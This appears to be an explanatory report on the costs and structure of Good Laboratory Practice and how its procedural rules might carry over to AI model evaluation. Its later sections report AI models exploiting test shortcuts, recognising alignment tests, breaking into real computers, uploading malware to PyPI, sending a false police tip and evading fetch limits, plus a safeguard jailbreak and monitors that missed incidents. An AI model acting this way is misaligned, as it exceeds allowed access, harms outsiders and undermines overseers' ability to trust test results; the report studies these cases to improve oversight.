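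The burden would have varied greatly with company size. FDA estimated that compliance would have cost dental equipment makers with fewer than ten employees 1.9% to 8.9% of annual sales, and those with between 100 and 499 employees at most 0.04%. However, FDA did not know how many of the smallest firms sponsored safety studies, and some would have paid less than the average sponsor.

PRIA, PolicyRisk's automated service for tracking federal rules, reports that FDA estimated in a 2026 notice that the rules already in force require 517,849 hours of reporting a year from 300 respondents. That is about 1,700 hours each, or a little less than one full-time job. If each respondent completes about 60 studies a year, as FDA assumed in 2016, reporting takes about 29 hours a study. This excludes record-keeping, but a laboratory would have to write some kind of report for its client even without GLP.

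Those hours matter more for cheaper studies. In 2019 the OECD put the price of a repeated-dose toxicity study at about €316,000 and that of a skin irritation study at about €2,200. An extra day of paperwork could add noticeably to the price of the skin irritation study but would hardly affect that of the toxicity study. These prices do not show how much GLP itself adds. Measuring that would require comparing GLP and non-GLP quotes for the same design, because a study done outside GLP may also use fewer animals or examine fewer tissues.

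### How OECD arrived at 309 million euros

Companies that sell in several countries recover some of this money because Mutual Acceptance of Data spares them repeat tests. *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (OECD, 2019) estimated that the OECD's work on chemicals saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year.

| Source of the saving or cost | Millions of euros a year |
|---|---|
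| No repeat tests of new pesticides | 206.9 |
| No repeat tests of new biocides, such as disinfectants | 61.3 |
| Fewer tests of new industrial chemicals | 44.7 |
| Shared formats for pesticide applications and reviews | 4.2 |
| Fewer tests of existing industrial chemicals | 0.8 |
| Cost of OECD staff and meetings | −8.4 |
| Net saving | 309.5 |

The pesticide figure accounts for about two thirds of the total. The OECD assumed that companies introduce 11 new pesticides a year, spend €21.5 million testing each one, and sell each one in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. It also assumed that without the common system, a company would have to repeat 35% of the tests for each additional region. The annual saving is therefore 11 × €21.5 million × 35% × 2.5 additional regions, or €206.9 million.

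The 35% share matters most and is the hardest to check. It comes from a 2018 survey that asked companies to imagine a world without the common system. OECD's *Annex A. Responses from the survey of governments and industry* gives the average answers but not the number of companies that replied. The pesticide saving would fall to €118 million if the share were 20% and rise to €296 million if it were 50%. OECD considers 35% conservative because it doubts that countries would accept so much data from unfamiliar methods. That seems plausible, but the companies that answered benefit from the system.

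OECD's introduction to the 1981 Decision credits the €309 million to Mutual Acceptance of Data alone. This slightly overstates its share, since about €9 million comes from shared formats and OECD's computer methods for predicting toxicity. The estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out drugs and food additives. It includes no monetary value for the animals spared, though mutual acceptance spares about 22,800 a year for new industrial chemicals alone.

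A bigger limitation is that the OECD did not deduct what laboratories spend on GLP or what governments spend on inspecting them. It compared the present system with one in which each country has its own slightly different version of GLP, so laboratories would have compliance costs either way. The €309 million is therefore the value of having common rules and test methods, and we can't conclude from it that GLP saves more money than it costs.

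Suppose a set of tests costs €3 million under GLP and would cost €2 million without it, using the one-third share from 1979. Under mutual acceptance, the company pays €3 million however many markets it enters. Without GLP or mutual acceptance, it would pay €2 million in its first market and €0.7 million in each additional market to repeat 35% of the tests. The total would be €2.7 million for two markets and €3.4 million for three. On these assumptions, GLP saves a company money only if it sells in at least three markets, so a large exporter gains and a company that sells only at home pays more. The calculation leaves out the benefit of keeping false data from reaching regulators, which is the main purpose of the rules.

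### Who runs the laboratories

FDA's 1984 inventory shows who was doing this work a few years after the rules took effect.

| Owner of the laboratory | Number in the United States | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contract laboratory | 174 | 41% |
| Sponsor | 165 | 39% |
| University | 72 | 17% |
| Government | 14 | 3% |

These are shares of laboratories, not of studies, so a university department that analysed blood for one study would count as much as a contract laboratory that ran hundreds. Universities therefore probably produced well under 17% of the data. FDA's 2016 analysis counted 300 test facilities but did not divide them by owner. FDA conceded that it might have missed academic laboratories, because the industry statistics it used do not list them separately. Its count cannot show whether the university share has grown or shrunk since 1984.

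A university can limit GLP to a single unit with its own rooms, SOPs and archive, because FDA said in 1979 that it would not inspect an organisation's basic research division unless the division did work for the safety-testing unit. If the GLP unit sends samples to the chemistry department, only the people, equipment and procedures used for that analysis have to comply. The unit can also do without permanent quality assurance staff, which FDA knew many small laboratories could not afford.

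The unit still needs enough work to cover its fixed costs. Suppose it spends $300,000 a year on quality assurance, its archive and validated systems. This adds $5,000 to the cost of each study if it runs 60 a year, but $100,000 if it runs three. A small group that evaluates AI models would have the same problem. University laboratories also depend on doctoral students, who leave after a few years and take their training with them. A GLP unit may need paying clients to stay open, which would make it depend on sponsors much as a contract laboratory does.

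Universities can also leave the GLP work to a government laboratory, as in CLARITY-BPA, but few chemicals will ever get such a large programme.

### How cost affects the evidence

A company that needs approval for a pesticide has a good reason to pay for GLP, since regulators may refuse its studies otherwise. A university researcher usually has no such reason, because compliance would use up grant money and the researcher can publish without it. At the 1979 prices, $500,000 would have paid for two rat studies under GLP or three of the same design without it. A scientist who wanted to know whether a finding was real might reasonably choose three studies over two with better records.

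GLP studies therefore come mostly from companies with a product to defend, and they address the questions the law requires those companies to answer. Academic researchers are more likely to study an unusual effect or a chemical already on the market, but they usually don't follow GLP. If regulators give GLP studies more weight, the cost of compliance indirectly affects whose evidence counts, even if every official is impartial and every company study is honest.

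Regulators can use studies done outside GLP, as EFSA did when it set its 2023 limit for BPA. FDA expects a company to submit independent safety studies of its product, even though the company had no control over them. The company can rely on such a study if it shows that the study is valid.

That procedure works better for studies that found no harm, because a company will track down a professor's notebooks to defend such a study. It has no reason to do so for a study that found tumours, so someone at the agency would have to ask for the notebooks, and the professor may not have kept them.

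## Procedural standards for AI evaluation compared with Good Laboratory Practice

Evaluators of AI models have no equivalent of Part 58 or the OECD Principles to comply with. But since 2025, government institutes, researchers and one leading developer have published advice on how to run an evaluation or what to report about it. Nearly all of it is voluntary, and some was still in draft in December 2026.

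### Advice on running an evaluation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and technical standards. In January 2026 its AI centre released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the results. The draft covers choosing and running a benchmark, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes them as preliminary.

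Comments on the draft closed on 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who had tested 14 models, objected that NIST treated the number of trials per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It argued that repeated trials should be a basic requirement because an AI agent (a model that works through a task with software tools) often gets different results on the same task. An agent that succeeds in 70% of attempts will usually pass a single trial but has an 83% chance of failing at least one of five.

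The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published a guide for outside evaluators in July 2026. The guide builds on NIST's draft and has no legal force. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, calls it the network's first guidance on best practice. The network wants evaluators to define what they are measuring, design the protocol, document the changes they make and keep full logs.

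The guide does not cover the interpretation of results, attacks on a model's safeguards, or uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model than with existing tools such as internet search. The network considers many of the guide's practices suitable for testing agents too, but leaves the problems specific to agents to other documents. Much of the work on dangerous capabilities therefore falls at least partly outside the guide.

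NIST has begun to cover more of this. In August 2026 it released a draft framework, NIST AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). It took comments on the draft until 6 October (NIST, 2026). NIST released its newest draft, on uplift, on 24 November, and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST has also added to the name of its AI centre, changing it from CAISI to CAISSI.

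In a May 2026 post on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks evaluators to state what kind of claim they are testing. It says they need the strongest credible harness to find out the most a model can do, and the same tasks, scoring and budget to compare two models. If a model is still improving at the largest budget they can manage, OpenAI wants them to report the score as a lower bound. The advice is sensible but not binding, and it comes from a company whose own models are among those tested.

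### Advice on what to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers at research and evaluation groups including GovAI, METR and SecureBio wrote it in consultation with 23 experts, some from AI companies. Under STREAM, a developer's report should identify the model version and active safeguards, describe how testers drew out the model's abilities, and compare the model's score with that of human experts or explain why it doesn't. The developer should also state what result would have changed its conclusion, and whether it committed to this beforehand. Like GLP, STREAM does not rate the test itself, so a poorly designed test could meet the standard if the developer described it fully.

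*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the STREAM checklist with three developers' reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria counted, at least one report fully met eight, at least one partly met another eight, and none met the other seven. No report included an example question, fully described how testers had elicited the model's abilities, or specified a result that would have disproved the developer's conclusion. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. The checklist did not exist when the developers wrote these reports, so later reports may be better.

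The Canadian government's advice is broader. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the department that houses Canada's AI safety institute, proposes that all evaluators disclose their purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. It illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The model's score on similar questions could plausibly be from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

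ISED also wants evaluators to withhold some details, such as questions about making weapons or instructions for getting around safeguards. Evaluators can share these details with governments or the developer and give the public a general description. As a further safeguard, McCaslin and colleagues propose showing withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the developer's report.

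### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act obliges developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or help with weapons. The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to the network, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is true of the test as the evaluators ran it, externally valid if it also holds outside the test, and reproducible if someone else can get it again with the same data, code and conditions.

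The first two of these concern the quality of the evidence, which FDA deliberately left out of GLP. Only reproducibility resembles GLP's requirement for records that let an outsider reconstruct the study, and the aims still differ. An inspector can reconstruct a 90-day rat study from its records without being able to repeat it, whereas an AI evaluator with the right access can often run the test again.

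On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). People outside the arrangement therefore cannot judge an evaluation against the framework. Part 58, by contrast, is public, so laboratories and their critics can read it before an inspection.

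### The provisions compared

These documents mostly take their models from other fields. McCaslin and colleagues cite reporting guidelines for clinical trials and advance registration of social science studies, and the Princeton researchers cite aviation and nuclear power. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) mentions REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which requires GLP for toxicity tests, but only as an example of rules for evaluating chemicals. The comparison in the table is therefore this reference's own.

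| GLP provision | Nearest counterpart for AI evaluations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A study plan signed before work starts | A protocol designed first, and preferably reviewed and approved before testing | Voluntary |
| One study director responsible for the whole study | None in the guidance described above | Absent |
| Recorded amendments and deviations | A record of each change to the prompts or settings, the reason for it and its effect | Voluntary |
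| Raw data kept in their original form | Full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and of the grading | Voluntary |
| Quality assurance by staff who take no part in the study | Checks on transcripts and grades, with no rule about who makes them | Partial and voluntary |
| A signed statement of compliance | An outside body's statement about details the developer withholds | Partial and voluntary |
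| An archive with a named person in charge | Advice to retain logs, with no set period | Partial and voluntary |
| Government inspection | Powers to demand information and test models in the EU, and agreements with developers in the United States | Binding in the EU, voluntary in the United States |

#### Planning and changing the test

The network considers preregistration best practice. Evaluators would document and approve their experiments and draft the report before they start setting up the model. This goes further than GLP, which requires a plan but not a draft report. Under STREAM, developers only have to disclose whether they preregistered which results would have changed their conclusions.

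A plan for an AI evaluation is harder to set in advance because testers often have to adjust their prompts to find out what a model can do. If they keep adjusting until it does well on the final questions, the score may reflect prompts that happen to suit those questions. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into separate sets. With a 200-question benchmark, for example, testers might explore with four questions, refine their prompts on 150 and use the other 46 only once, for the reported score. Using fewer questions makes that score less precise. A model that gets half of the 46 right has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

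The exploratory work resembles a range-finding study, which FDA exempts from GLP, but the network wants records even of settings that testers tried and discarded. If testers find a fault during the evaluation, the network also advises them to document it, consider rerunning the affected part and record what they did. A study director handles a deviation in much the same way, but the network does not require a particular person to make the decision.

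The lack of a study director matters most when several organisations share the work. For example, a developer might choose the model version, a contractor might write the questions, and an outside group might run the test and have another AI model grade the answers. If the grader marked correct answers as wrong, each organisation could say it did its own part properly, whereas under GLP a study director would have signed to accept responsibility for the whole study.

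#### Transcripts as raw data

AI evaluators have an advantage over toxicologists because software can record everything the model receives and produces. The network tells them to keep these logs, the grader's logs and the version of the evaluation code, and to label which runs were for debugging and which were for the final result. An auditor could trace a reported score back to individual answers, much as they would trace an average weight back to J.M.'s sheet.

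Transcripts can change the result of an evaluation because they show how a model succeeded, which a success rate alone does not. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests instead of doing the work. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about six hours.

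Reading every transcript of a long task is impractical, so NIST's centre, CAISI, has built AI tools to search them for cheating, as *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes. The network advises evaluators to check a sample of such tools' results against human judgement.

NIST's draft lists publishing transcripts only as an "emerging practice", but the Princeton University researchers want it treated as a prerequisite for judging safety. When they tested AI customer service agents, they found from transcripts that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the accuracy scores did not reveal. GLP laboratories do not publish their raw data either, but an inspector can demand to see them. The network's guide also has no counterpart to GLP's audit trail, so someone could alter a stored log without breaching any of the guide's recommendations.

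#### Checks, signatures and inspection

Evaluators check their work. The network recommends reading transcripts of failed runs, comparing automated grades with human ones and using small trial runs to catch faults early. But the person who wrote the test can do all of these checks, and none of the guidance calls for a quality assurance unit that reports separately to management.

The outside statement that McCaslin and colleagues recommend is narrower than a GLP compliance statement. It covers only sensitive details that readers cannot see, whereas a study director signs for the validity of all the data. A separate NIST draft on AI documentation, NIST AI 300-1, comes closer to a compliance claim. Adoption is voluntary, but an organisation may claim conformity only if its documents meet the stated requirements, which would give readers something definite to check. FDA has a stronger remedy,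 because it can refuse a study whose compliance statement is false.

The network warns that logs may become impossible to interpret without a record of the model version, provider, code and settings, but it does not set a storage period or make anyone responsible for the archive. A small evaluation group could therefore follow the guide and still delete all its records a year later.

The greatest difference is in inspection. Paskov and colleagues summarise the EU AI Office's powers under the Act, which include demanding information, evaluating a model itself or through independent experts, requiring safety measures, and taking a model off the market. The Act also provides for fines. The power to evaluate a model goes beyond the powers of a GLP inspector, who cannot repeat a rat study. But the Office's powers apply to developers and their models, and do not amount to routine visits in which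 inspectors check an evaluator's past work against its logs.

In the United States, CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations and makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It has also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It needs the developer's cooperation to assess a closed model.

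### The position of outside evaluators

An AI developer is in much the same position as a sponsor, but it also does much of the testing itself. It may use questions from outside firms. For example, according to Reed and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's report included bioweapons questions from the consultancy Deloitte. A model's safety report can therefore combine the developer's own tests, tests that others designed and the developer ran, and tests that outsiders ran.

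The guidance barely covers who should pay outside evaluators. ISED wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can decide whether they need further independent testing. Neither the network's guide nor OpenAI's post has any rule about fees. An evaluator funded by donations or a government does not depend on developers' fees, but it still needs the developer's permission to test the next model before release.

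Developers also decide how much evaluators can see. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given METR and another evaluation group, Apollo Research, access to its models' reasoning traces, which record their intermediate reasoning. Apollo used them when it tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, so its answers alone gave no sign of a problem. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a version of the test without that threat.

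Developers can help evaluators in ways that also influence the test. OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. It also supplied the harmful requests for the UK institute's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, though the testers still found a single method that got the model to answer all of them. Refusing such help could make a test worse, because a developer knows its model best, as a sponsor does its chemical. It would be more useful to record what help the evaluators received and which parts of the test the developer chose.

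According to McCaslin and colleagues, developers often prepare their reports on tight commercial schedules, which makes errors and misjudgements more likely. Under STREAM, a report should therefore state how long people had to interpret the results before the model went on sale.

OECD advises keeping a sponsor's comments on a draft report. OpenAI's post has no similar advice and does not cover whether a developer may edit an outside report or delay its publication. When the results appear only in the developer's report, as Apollo's warning about an early Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's system card, readers depend on the developer to present them fairly. STREAM partly addresses this problem by having developers describe any notable disagreements over what the results mean. Reed and colleagues handled a similar conflict by sending their ratings to the three companies and considering any objections,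 but made the final decision themselves.

Proposals to oversee evaluators have focused on setting standards and increasing disclosure. McCaslin and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Staufer and others for "audit cards", on which evaluators would report details such as their computing resources, their access to data and whether an independent party had reviewed the work. The cards would help readers judge an evaluator but would not stop an unqualified one from working.

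Paskov and colleagues proposed a more formal arrangement, a taskforce of vetted independent researchers within the bodies that the AI Act created. They wanted it to maintain evaluation standards and update them as models and risks changed, because they feared rigid rules could hold back a young field. One option was to place it within the scientific panel that advises on the Act. The taskforce would do some of the work that OECD's expert groups do for GLP, but someone else would still have to visit the evaluators and compare their reports with their logs.

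## How far the approach carries over to AI evaluation

The voluntary guidance for AI evaluators includes no study director, no independent quality assurance unit and no routine inspection. A government could require all three without deciding which tests evaluators must run. The case for such a conduct-only standard rests on four premises:

- Experts disagree about which tests best reveal dangerous capabilities.
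- Tests go out of date within months as models improve.
- Evaluators can agree on how to plan, record and check a test even if they disagree about which one to run.
- If evaluators keep comparable records, other people can judge the results for themselves.

### How well the premises hold up

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute considered the science of AI evaluation too young for outside evaluators to certify that a system is safe. It had not settled whether to build new tests around narrow tasks or larger, more realistic ones, or when a quick automated test could replace a thorough one.

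Tests also go out of date quickly. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that many evaluators used to ask a model a question and judge the answer, but current models use tools and work through many steps. A published question becomes less useful once it appears in training data. Few tests would still be useful after an approval process as long as ToxTracker's. Anthropic was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and by September it was testing Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Some measures last longer than the tasks used to produce them. METR still estimates the length of task a model can complete, and after adding tasks and changing its software, it retested models with the new setup.

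Recent evidence suggests that evaluators can share rules of conduct. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet reachable. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed practices that the company now asks of every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Evaluators should check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed, and monitor runs as they happen. They can still use different exercises. Anthropic set these terms much as a sponsor might for a contract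 laboratory, so a government would still need its own way to enforce them.

Good records allowed Anthropic to correct its first explanation of the same incidents. In July, it said Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had restarted the model from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on attacking. Nobody could have corrected the first account from a success rate alone. But Anthropic was re-examining its own records. Outsiders depended on the one transcript it published and on METR, to which it had promised wide access for an independent investigation.

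### Whether toxicology is a fair precedent

The FDA issued its conduct rules in December 1978, more than two years before OECD countries adopted harmonised Test Guidelines. This precedent supports issuing conduct rules for AI evaluation without waiting for international agreement on tests.

However, toxicologists already had shared methods. People at FDA's 1979 briefings asked about 90-day and two-year rat studies as familiar methods. Adrian Gross found IBT's cancer-free rats suspicious because he knew that some rats would normally get cancer. An evaluator who sees a model fail every task in a new test has no such norm to compare the result with.

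The precedent is therefore good evidence that rules for conducting tests can work before governments formally agree on the tests, but weaker evidence that they can work before a field has common methods. AI evaluation has common methods in some areas more than others. Capture-the-flag exercises are widely used, for example, while tests of whether a model would act dangerously on its own are much less settled.

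Other fields may offer better precedents. Microsoft's 2025 white paper *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on eight case studies by independent academic and industry experts to recommend ways for policymakers to strengthen AI evaluation and governance. Microsoft develops and sells AI systems, so it has an interest in what policymakers decide.

### Good conduct with the wrong test

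The plan for a feeding study usually refers to a Test Guideline that many countries have agreed on. An AI evaluator could write an easy test into the plan, carry it out perfectly and still comply with a standard that covers only how tests are conducted.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what must be true before a model's failure in a test counts as evidence of safety. The evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. The test tasks must be ones the model would have to manage before it could do the dangerous thing itself. The evaluators must also have drawn out the model's full ability. For example, a test might ask a model to design a piece of laboratory equipment because the testers assume that nobody could make a certain toxin without it. If the model knows a method that doesn't need the equipment, its failure is only weak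 evidence of safety.

Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluators might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since evaluators can consult experts who know what an attacker could do. They saw no clear way to do so for a model acting on its own, because it might find a route to harm that no human had considered.

Their remedy is to make developers publish their assumptions when it is safe to do so, and justify them to outside experts. A conduct standard could include part of this. The study director would list the assumptions next to the conclusion, and an inspector would check that the list was there without judging whether the assumptions were right. Even this goes beyond GLP, since in 1987 the FDA stopped requiring study plans to justify the choice of test system. It would still be worth doing, because AI evaluators have no Test Guideline in which someone else has already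 justified the method.

The list could become boilerplate, as compliance statements sometimes do. Barnett and Thiergart wanted a stronger penalty, stopping development if the justifications were inadequate. Someone would then have to judge the science, which a conduct-only standard is meant to avoid.

A regulator in a hurry might also find an evaluation reassuring just because it is compliant, much as assessors can mistake a high Klimisch score for proof that a study suits the question. Critics can fairly object that a standard covering only conduct might make poor tests more persuasive. Evaluators who claim compliance should therefore state that the claim covers only how they did the work.

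### A careful record of a weak effort

A negative result needs more support than a positive one, and in AI evaluation much of that support has to come from elicitation. Suppose a model can break into a practice network in 5% of attempts. An evaluator who tries ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes. The evaluator could still sign the plan, keep every log and truthfully report a score of zero. If each attempt costs $200, an attacker who keeps trying would spend about $4,000 on average to succeed once, which a criminal group could easily afford.

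More attempts would reveal that ability, but other weaknesses in the test are harder to see. The harness might lack a tool that an attacker would have, or the model might refuse some tasks. UK AISI's evaluators tried different prompts, further training, software tools and ways around safeguards, but said they still had a long way to go before they could claim to come close to what a well-motivated attacker could get from a model.

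The obvious reply is to record how much effort went into the test. OpenAI wants reports to give the number of attempts, the tokens, the time and the cost, and where possible the expected cost of each success. It also asks how many refusals affected the results. With this information, a reader could see that ten attempts were too few. A rough equivalent in GLP is the record of the dose, because nobody could interpret a finding that the rats stayed healthy without knowing how much they were given.

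But toxicologists can usually tell when a dose is high enough, because the rats eventually fall ill. An evaluator who puts more effort into elicitation may never reach a comparable point. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggested giving evaluators more access than attackers would have, such as a version of the model without safety training. If even that version fails at the task, the result is more convincing. There is no similar comparison for a model acting on its own, because evaluators would need to know its true limit.

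A positive control would help with a narrower problem, which is that some exercises may be impossible to solve. If a file is missing or the target computer is offline, every model will fail, and their scores of zero will look like evidence of safety. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each exercise is solvable in principle before they run it, though mainly because a model that cannot complete an exercise is more likely to look for a way outside its permitted scope. A conduct standard could require this check without specifying the exercise, much as GLP requires a laboratory to show that its instruments work.

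### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a rat, a language model might behave differently because a safety study will decide whether a product goes on sale. GPT-5.5 often suspected that Apollo Research was testing it and still answered correctly, but another model might deliberately do badly.

A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not, and sometimes noted that its next step would work either way. When researchers questioned it afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

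This is a serious problem for a standard based on records, because a complete record of the reasoning may still mislead readers. Anthropic's analysts relied too heavily on the model's reasoning in July. An automated monitor that Anthropic tested later would also have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

Evaluators also cannot easily settle the matter with another test. Anthropic built simulations of the incident, in which Mythos 5 often acted in seriously harmful ways and two newer models did so far less often. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the result meant for real systems.

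Records still help, although they cannot show what a model believed. Someone with the full transcript can remove a clue that the model might have used to recognise the test, rerun the model from the same point and compare its actions. An evaluator could also state in the plan how staff will look for signs of recognition, and report how often they found them. A GLP-style rule could require both, but it could not make a test realistic enough to predict how a model will behave outside the test. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and the company considers such prediction an open research problem.

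### Deadlines and costs

The method for a rat study requires at least 90 days, but the time available for an AI evaluation often depends on the developer's release date. UK AISI planned three levels of testing. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests with more manual work would take another week or two. The most thorough tests, which could include studies of people using the model, might take several weeks.

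Evaluators would move to the slower tests only if the quick ones gave a concerning or surprising result. This saves time, but a false negative in the first week could end the evaluation. UK AISI acknowledged that it did not know how often this would happen.

A group could do much of the procedural work, such as writing SOPs, training staff and validating grading software, before the developer supplies the model. It would then only need to add the details of that model to the study plan. This would not lengthen a short testing period, but the evaluators would not have to choose between testing and paperwork in the final week.

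Cost is harder to assess because evaluators rarely publish what they spend, but it can grow quickly. Suppose a group gives a model 50 tasks, with five attempts at each and a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt. At $5 per million tokens, the tests cost $12,500. With 100 million tokens per attempt, they cost $125,000. The larger budget may give a better result, but a university group might not be able to afford it.

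Software produces logs automatically, and storing them costs little compared with these amounts. Reading them is harder. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. When the company looked for similar cases, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. Few outside evaluators could review logs on that scale. Hardened test environments and live monitoring also need specialist staff.

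A standard could reduce the burden by exempting exploratory work, as the FDA does for range-finding studies, and by letting small groups share quality assurance staff. Free software such as Inspect, which UK AISI publishes and uses to run its own tests, also helps because small groups do not have to build their own. Without such measures, a standard could leave evaluation to a few well-funded organisations and the developers, who have the most to gain from a reassuring result.

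### Claude's actions on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described four kinds of behaviour on real systems. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and considered the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

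In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it submitted a message through a form on the Philadelphia police department's page on unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description near the scene. The police system marked the message as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the message on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

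Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but they did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thought clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of its report. A signed study plan would have given a second person a chance to notice the gap, though that person might not have thought of police tip forms.

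GLP might not have applied, because it exempts exploratory work, and inventing example tasks sounds more like that than like a safety test meant to support a release. The exemption makes sense for a small rat study whose effects stay inside the laboratory. But exploratory work with an AI agent that has internet access can affect outsiders as much as a formal evaluation can, so a standard for AI would need to cover exploratory work at least for containment.

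GLP also has little to offer on containment. Its rules on premises mainly protect the study from outside interference, while other laws protect the public from what a laboratory handles. A GLP-style procedure could still catch containment mistakes. If staff had been required to check for an internet connection before each run and sign the result, as laboratory staff check a balance before weighing rats, they could have discovered the open connection behind the July incidents.

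The same check would not have helped when the access was intentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, as was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. A GLP inspector could have found that the connection matched the plan and that staff had recorded everything. The fault was in the test's design, and the institute has since changed its practice.

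Anthropic's logs seem to have been adequate, since in October it could still quote what Claude had written on the police form. Finding the right logs was harder. Its first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. A master schedule listing every evaluation and its network access would have made such an omission easier to notice. Record-keeping of this kind is ordinary under GLP and is probably the part of the system that AI developers could copy most directly.

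GLP's rules on conduct would only partly address slow review. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. An independent quality assurance unit could have objected to that practice, but GLP allows sampling and sets no deadline for warning outsiders affected by a study.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since adopted faster controls. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that in October Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

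In the feeding study, staff look for dead and dying rats twice a day because Test Guideline No. 408 requires it. GLP only ensures that they do so and record it. An AI evaluation standard that covered only conduct would leave each evaluator to decide how often someone checks what the model is doing, unless it also set that interval.
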